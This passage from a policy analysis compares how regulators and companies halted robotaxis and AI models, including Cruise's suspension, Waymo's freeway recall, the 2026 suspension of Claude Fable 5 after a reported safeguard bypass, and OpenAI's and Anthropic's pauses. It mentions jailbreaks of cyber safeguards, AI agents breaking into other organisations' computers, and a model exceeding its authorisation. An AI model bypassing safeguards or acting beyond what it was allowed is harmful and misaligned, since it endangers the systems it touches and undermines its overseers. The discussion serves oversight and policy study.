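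DMV officials met Cruise the next day. According to the California DMV's (2023) suspension order, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. Officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It could also demand a hearing, but doing so would not delay the suspension. Two days after the suspension, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states.

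Cruise denied that it had withheld the video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's finding that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. The firm concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had interfered with some showings. Smith (2024), a specialist in the law of automated driving, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not describe General Motors' internal discussions.

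The financial penalties were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It also admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA, and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension was probably not the only reason, but losing its main market for more than a year must have cost Cruise far more than the fines.

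### Counting crashes

A robotaxi is much easier to monitor than a chatbot because observers can generally agree on whether a crash has happened, and the distance driven provides a measure of exposure. Crash counts can mislead without that measure. If a company drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes, its crash rate has fallen by a quarter. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

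Human drivers also provide a background rate for crashes. Waymo said in 2025 that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that two independent analyses supported the company's claim that its cars are safer. Such comparisons need care because robotaxis may drive on different roads and in different weather from the average motorist.

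Many of San Francisco's complaints had no such comparison. A car that stalls in front of a fire engine may never appear in crash statistics, and human drivers rarely abandon a working car in a traffic lane. Companies did not have to report unplanned stops, and the public could see only redacted versions of other operating data. A board that tracked only crashes would have missed much of what worried the fire department.

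### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are the most important endpoint, but they are rare. American drivers have recently had a little over one road death per 100 million miles. Suppose the rate is exactly one, and a robotaxi company has driven *m* miles without a death. If its cars were just as dangerous as human drivers, the probability of such a record would be e^(−*rm*), where *r* is the human death rate per mile. For that probability to be no more than 5 percent, the company needs:

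$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{r} = 300 \text{ million miles}$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a death rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles.

Robotaxis with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. A test that allows some deaths needs more miles. The table gives the miles needed for at least an 80 percent chance of showing that the robotaxis' death rate is lower than human drivers', with a 5 percent risk of wrongly concluding this about cars that are no safer. The last column assumes 2 million miles a week, Waymo's pace in late 2025. Its fleet has since grown, so it would now need less time.

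| True death rate compared with human drivers | Miles needed | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% lower | about 630 million | 6 years |
| 50% lower | about 1.9 billion | 19 years |
| 20% lower | about 14 billion | 140 years |

A regulator therefore can't wait for fatality statistics before allowing an expansion. It can use injury crashes as a proxy, since they are roughly 40 times as common as road deaths in the United States. Waymo could detect a halving of the rate of injury crashes in about six months. But a fleet with few minor crashes could still have a rare fault that kills people, especially on faster roads than the ones where it built its safety record.

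### A suspension without a stopping rule

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for suspending a company: its cars are unsafe for public use, it has misrepresented safety information, its conduct makes testing an "unreasonable risk", or public safety requires an immediate halt. None specifies a crash rate. The restart criteria were equally general. Cruise had to correct its failings to the DMV's satisfaction, and there was no time limit.

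A numerical rule might not have stopped Cruise, because a limit on injury crashes per million miles would have counted the accident of 2 October as one crash, the same as a crash that sprained someone's wrist. Officials were alarmed by how the car behaved after the impact and by Cruise's failure to tell them about it. Nobody had thought to write a rule for a car that drives off with a person underneath it, but officials' general powers let them act on one unusual event, much as a few unusual blood clots led to the vaccine pause.

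But those powers left the decision to the officials' judgement, and nobody could tell beforehand how many blocked fire engines would prompt them to act. A written threshold for common failures would have forced a review when Cruise reached it, and the regulator could have kept its general powers for unforeseen failures.

A threshold is useful only if the data behind it is reliable, and Cruise owned the cameras and recorded the footage. Its cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the accident, partly because the DMV did not know what had happened. One proposed remedy is to put independent evaluators inside companies. Outsiders can see some robotaxi failures directly. Emergency crews reported blocked streets, and Austin's school district documented 19 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. A chatbot's conversations usually have no witnesses, so a board would depend even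 more on the developer's records.

### The 2026 rules

California adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations in April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy ordinary cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to test for another 25,000 miles and update its safety case before it later expands its operations.

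Driving the required mileage can reveal common faults, but the mileage is far too low for a useful estimate of how often serious crashes happen. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so even an average driver would probably cover 50,000 miles without one.

The new reporting duties are more useful. Companies must report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which deals with one of San Francisco's main complaints. Police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law, and companies have 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices give the DMV information that companies don't control, although most of its data still come from the companies.

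The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather conditions it drives in without suspending its permit. This lets it impose the kind of fleet cut it could only ask Cruise to make in August 2023. The announcement includes no numerical trigger for such a restriction, only the requirement that it be "necessary for public safety".

### Waymo's freeway recall

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks in spring 2026. Six incidents in April involved closed ramps in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

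The day after the May incidents, an internal safety committee at Waymo restricted freeway driving. In June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which it could update without bringing them in. It began sending out new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. City rides continued throughout. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrected an earlier version of the story, which said that Waymo was taking almost 4,000 robotaxis off the road.

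The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered roadworks on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it showed it had taken effective corrective action. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then suspended freeway rides in every other market too. By 20 November Waymo had filed another recall over closed freeway lanes but was still working on the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

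An earlier recall had a similar history. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a software release in August 2025 led Waymo's cars to stop for school buses and then drive on too soon, because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo updated the whole fleet in November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

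Software recalls are fast and cheap, so a company has little reason to delay them, but a recall doesn't by itself end exposure to the fault. In the freeway case, the pause in freeway driving ended exposure, and Waymo lifted the pause after judging for itself that the fault was fixed. The DMV's later restriction let a regulator decide when freeway driving could resume, while Waymo continued to carry passengers and gather data on city streets.

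A narrow restriction works only if officials know where the danger is. The incidents that led to the DMV's restriction on Waymo all happened on freeways, so barring its cars from freeways addressed that danger, though not the problems around school buses. Cruise's car could have made the same mistake after a collision on any street, and the DMV no longer trusted the company's account of what its cars did, so a full suspension was easier to justify. A chatbot developer could similarly switch off a faulty voice feature and leave the rest running, but GPT-4o's sycophancy could appear in almost any conversation, so OpenAI had to replace the whole model.

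## The government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5

California could bar Waymo from freeways because the company needs a state permit, but no federal law requires a permit to release an AI model. The US government used export controls to halt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its launch. Export controls are meant mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

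### Three days on sale and 19 days off

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

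Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, then reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that officials called Amodei and later complained that he had defended the model instead of shutting it down.

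At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world (extracts in News Times, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and calls the step unprecedented.

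Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

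### How serious the bypass was

The government had a plausible reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added, so a way around them might have given the public some of those abilities. The administration said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

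Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

These tests show that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves, but they are weaker evidence about the bypass, because Fable 5 and a weaker model would look alike on simple flaws even if the bypass also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. An outsider would want someone who doesn't work for Anthropic to try the technique on harder targets.

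Anthropic also argued, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, applying that standard consistently would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. Good evidence supports this. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards across many kinds of request within six hours, according to CNAS. The institute had also bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks, as Anthropic disclosed in its document describing the model. A bypass was therefore to be expected, and officials needed to know how much harm this one could do.

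### The order as a stopping rule

Before 12 June, the government had not published a description of what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June covered voluntary testing before release and did not address withdrawing a model already on sale.

The government also gave no comparison showing what an attacker could do with Fable 5 but not with existing models. Anthropic published such a comparison, but the government never said whether it had made one or what it found. The Commerce Department also did not consult other departments through an interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the law did not require one.

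The letter also did not include restart criteria. During the suspension, officials said Fable 5 could return when Anthropic had fixed the bypass. Mowshowitz thought that was impossible, because a model good enough to write secure code can also recognise insecure code. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

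Nobody has explained why 99 percent was enough. In a drug trial, a side effect in 1 percent of patients stays at about 1 percent, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The real risk may be much lower. Anthropic said the few answers that got through might not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and it could ban a user who kept trying. But a restart criterion for this kind of harm would need to limit how much an attacker could gain from repeated attempts, not only how often a single attempt succeeded.

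Although Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, it returned to some organisations before Fable 5 returned to anyone. The government could accept this because it had approved a list of users. In effect, it restarted the release in stages, beginning with the people it trusted. It did not publish a standard for getting onto the list.

### What the government did not publish

The government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Reporters obtained the text. Even a congressional office, that of Rep. Liccardo (2026), relied on public accounts and conversations with experts to describe the Commerce Department's actions in a letter to the department on 18 June.

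According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for technology reaching the wrong people, when he lifted the controls. The government does not appear to have released that evaluation. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. This is reassuring, though it comes from the company's summary of the government's tests.

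The legal basis is unpublished and doubtful. Lawyers think the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this power is poorly suited to a chatbot, because Lutnick's letter restricted the model, while foreign users receive only its answers.

### What acting quickly achieved

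The government halted Fable 5 before anyone had reported harm from the bypass, so a monitoring board that acted only on reported harm would not yet have paused it. Speed matters more for cyberattacks than for many other harms, because an attacker who has used a model to find a flaw still knows about it after the model is withdrawn. If the bypass had unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, a halt on the third day could have prevented much more damage than one on the thirtieth.

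On the published evidence, the suspension probably prevented very little. It also harmed security, because allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems lost access too. The order was poorly matched to the danger, since an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. A rule based on nationality would have left part of the risk in place even if Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly.

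Officials could have acted just as fast and explained more. The FDA can impose a clinical hold on a drug trial by telephone, but it must briefly state its reason at the time and give a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has fully answered the FDA's concerns, the agency must reply within 30 days. The officials who paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had no written threshold either, but they announced the six cases immediately and presented their evidence at a public meeting ten days later.

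A quick halt on weak evidence is easier to defend if it expires. The Commerce Department could, for instance, have suspended Fable 5 for a week while its own testers compared the bypassed model with its competitors. To extend the halt, the department would have had to show what the testers found.

Regular reviews might also have avoided the scramble. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so, whether or not a release is due. That would resemble a trial's schedule of interim analyses, and when someone reported a bypass, officials would already know what the model could do. Quarterly reviews would still miss a bypass discovered on a model's third day, so an emergency procedure would also be necessary.

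### A severity scale for bypasses

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments could agree on how serious a bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft of the scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the bypass on four questions and adds up the scores to find its level:

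- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- Breadth: for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the bypass 0 and stops there. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody could fix the problem soon, but cannot lower it.

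Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the bypass would have rated as serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would rate 0. The available tools serve as a baseline, much like the control group in a trial.

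This improves on an order with no stated measure, but it has a weakness as an endpoint. The rating can fall because other models have become more dangerous, including open-weight models that nobody can recall. If every developer releases a model that can find flaws in hospital software, bypassing any one of them adds little, yet hospitals are less safe than before. A regulator would need to track the total risk as well as what each bypass adds.

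The draft also does not specify which level should halt a release. Anthropic promises to start mitigations immediately for the most severe bypasses, but these need not include withdrawing the model. According to Anthropic, the bypass Amazon found, which led to Fable 5's suspension, provided no capability gain, so the scale would rate it as only informational. That rating may be right, but the company whose product was suspended wrote the scale, and the draft names no independent assessor. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft, and no later version seems to have appeared.

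Four days before the controls ended, CNAS proposed dividing the problem differently. It would rate a bypass by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the resulting information is, how many people can reproduce it, and whether it works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. Under the think tank's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce and rate reports. They would then match the response to the risk, from repairing the safeguard to limiting access to verified users and, at the extreme, closing the model to the public. CNAS set no numerical thresholds either, but its proposal would separate the assessor from the developer.

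### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 partners. It limited the release at the administration's request, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Altman wrote in an internal memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*.

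This was a staged rollout in which the government influenced the size of the first stage. It was much less disruptive than withdrawing Fable 5, because nobody lost a tool they were already using. Twenty expert organisations can also search hard for bypasses. They are far too few to reveal rare harms to ordinary users, but the government was not worried about those harms.

OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks, but neither it nor the government announced what results the preview had to produce first. The company also publicly objected to making government approval of access a long-term practice. OpenAI was not legally required to agree to the preview, but it had a strong reason to do so because its main competitor had just had two models suspended by a government letter.

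### Powers to block or withdraw a model

The European Commission has a legal power of this kind under the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, sometimes after an alert from a scientific panel. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, which broadly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

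The Commission must give its exact grounds. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a recall and does not specify how a withdrawn model returns. The developer can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case.

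Anthropic proposed an American version just before its own models were suspended. In his 10 June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the most capable AI models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that failed safety tests. The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) offers several options, under which an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The catastrophe would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI, or automated research that made those risks worse.

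The strictest option for limiting the agency would require it to ask a court to impose any remedy, rather than act on its own view of the risk. In an emergency the agency might act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The bill that Anthropic has since drafted defines catastrophe numerically.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November as Anthropic delayed training its next model. He wanted the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, according to Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026). Under his proposal, the authorities could also stop a model whose safeguards fell short of the standard for its capability level, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)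 explains. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.

| | Order of 12 June | EU AI Act | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National-security concern, with no published threshold | Breach of the rules, or serious concern about systemic risk | Inadequate evaluation, or significant risk of catastrophe | "Unacceptable risk", or safeguards too weak for the model's capability |
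| Decision-maker | Commerce secretary | European Commission | An agency, possibly only through a court | Government authorities |
| Evidence | Unpublished report of a bypass | Developer's documents and official evaluations | Risk reports and independent evaluations | Mandatory tests by an agency or licensed evaluators |
| Appeal | Very limited, because the 2018 statute excludes most ordinary court review | EU courts | Fast-track court review | A "well-defined administrative process" |
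| Route back | Negotiation | Commitments accepted by the Commission | Correcting the violation | By implication, meeting the standard |

The June framework would probably have left Fable 5 on sale. Amazon's report could have led to a halt only if the developer's assessment or an independent evaluator then found a significant risk of catastrophe. The European procedure could have produced a halt, but probably not within three days. Requiring more evidence, reasons or a hearing makes mistaken halts less likely but delays justified ones. A provisional halt that soon expires is the best compromise among these options, because officials can act before they have proof but cannot prolong the halt indefinitely while they look for it.

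### Abuse and capture

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that Amodei wants to give this power to a government that has already misused it. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic over government use of its technology, and Reason regards the June order as part of an attempt to punish a disfavoured company. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because it cut off close allies while officials were loosening restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

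The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial. The government had received a real report from a large company, lifted the order within three weeks, and also asked OpenAI to limit a release. But it can't easily refute the accusation without explaining its decision. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* argues that the problem lies in national-security tools themselves, which give officials so much discretion that they can use the same power for security or retaliation. On this view, narrowing the law would help more than having better-intentioned officials.

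The other danger is that companies capture the regulator and use safety rules to keep out competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This exempts small companies, but a large developer of open-weight models could still fall under rules drafted by a competitor that keeps its models closed.

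Limiting the agency's discretion would guard against political abuse, but it would shift power to the evaluators, and developers could look for the most lenient one. The framework suggests assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund. In clinical trials, the sponsor usually chooses and pays its own monitoring board, so the proposal is stricter in this respect.

Other critics think the November proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the big developers already test their models, and that requiring tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences.

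Congress may take up some of these ideas when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If Congress passed a law, the agency enforcing it would probably still answer to the president, so protection against abuse would depend largely on the courts.

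## OpenAI, Anthropic and the power to stop one's own product

Until Congress acts, the company that built an AI model will usually decide whether to hold it back in the United States. OpenAI shelved a new model in September 2026. Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, although earlier that year it had dropped a formal promise to pause.

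Like a clinical trial's sponsor, each company had the final say over whether to stop, but it also chose its own criteria, judged its own evidence and controlled when to restart.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board, as the committee had recommended after a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder lists three other members: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Under the 2024 arrangement, senior managers brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until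 the company has dealt with its concerns.

This makes the committee stronger than a trial monitoring board but less independent, because its members are directors of the company whose products they review. It also gets its information from managers instead of an independent statistician. A briefing on the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 would probably have been reassuring, since most of the test results were good.

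### What OpenAI held back in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the model's full abilities in that area for a small group of testers.

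Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI said it had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

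The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra came closest to following a written rule. OpenAI's risk framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the company limited access after deciding that the model had reached it. OpenAI said there was also a bar for GPT-6.1 Astra but did not say where it was set. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that the company had not publicly defined what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, another academic quoted there, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

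It is also unclear who made these decisions. Beaumont does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI does not appear to have explained the committee's part in the August pause or the restricted release either. Managers may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to object, in which case the committee's power affected the decision even though the committee never used it. Or the committee may have played no part.

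The September 2026 decision still suggests that OpenAI had changed. After the sycophantic update, it had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and this time it did. But circumstances had also changed, as companies faced growing pressure over misuse of their models, and OpenAI announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Barez welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

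### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once went further than OpenAI by promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such a promise resembles a stopping rule, because the company makes it before knowing what it will have to give up to keep it.

Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the promise. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such an exception is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones move ahead, and the public may be no safer.

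That is a serious argument, but the exception makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company has most reason to cut corners. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the exception would nearly always apply and Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause.

In late August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The old promise was evidently not necessary for a pause, but without it, outsiders can't say when Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

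### The November pause

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before the company refines the model's behaviour. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

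Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, says the pause would last until the company got better at flagging misuse. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays".

Two other measures support the claim that this was more than a gesture. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Safety research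 is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has published no test that an outsider could apply to that progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It nevertheless accepts that Anthropic did move the date, because the company had described a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

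The pause also did not reduce anyone's exposure to the models already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continued inside the company.

### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a public offering that raised $81 billion. They rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. That rise does not by itself show that investors reward caution.

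But many other things could have moved the price that day. Tech Trenches says the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which obliges some funds to buy them. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed them. The essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it bought from other companies, a passage that drew attention as shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about a training delay.

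Economists usually test such a claim by estimating how a share would have moved without the news, based on its past relationship with the market. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few for a useful estimate. They had also been volatile, with the company's value reaching $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. Although the shares rose after the announcement, they might have risen further without the delay.

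### How commercial pressure works

The simplest pressure is lost revenue. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in three months would earn a company an extra $50 million, but with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so society would do better if the company waited. The company compares the $50 million with what it expects to pay itself:

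$$\text{expected cost to the company} = p \times s \times D$$

Here *p* is the chance of damage, *D* is its size and *s* is the share the company would have to pay. If courts made it pay a fifth of the damage, its expected cost would be 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $20 million, and it would profit from releasing early. Waiting is better for the company only if its share exceeds half.

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with safety law. That would help ensure that companies pay for a large share of the harm they cause. But courts may struggle to trace a harm to one model, and a company can't pay more than it has, so people with claims against Character.AI may not be paid in full.

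Rivals add a different kind of pressure. The table shows the payoffs for two hypothetical developers that must each decide whether to pause. Higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

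Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", amounts to changing these payoffs. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Suppose a developer that continued while its rival paused lost so many staff and customers that its payoff fell from 4 to 2. Each developer would then prefer to pause if it expected the other to pause. But each would still prefer to continue if it expected the other to continue, so reputation alone would not be enough. Each would also need a way to check what the other was doing.

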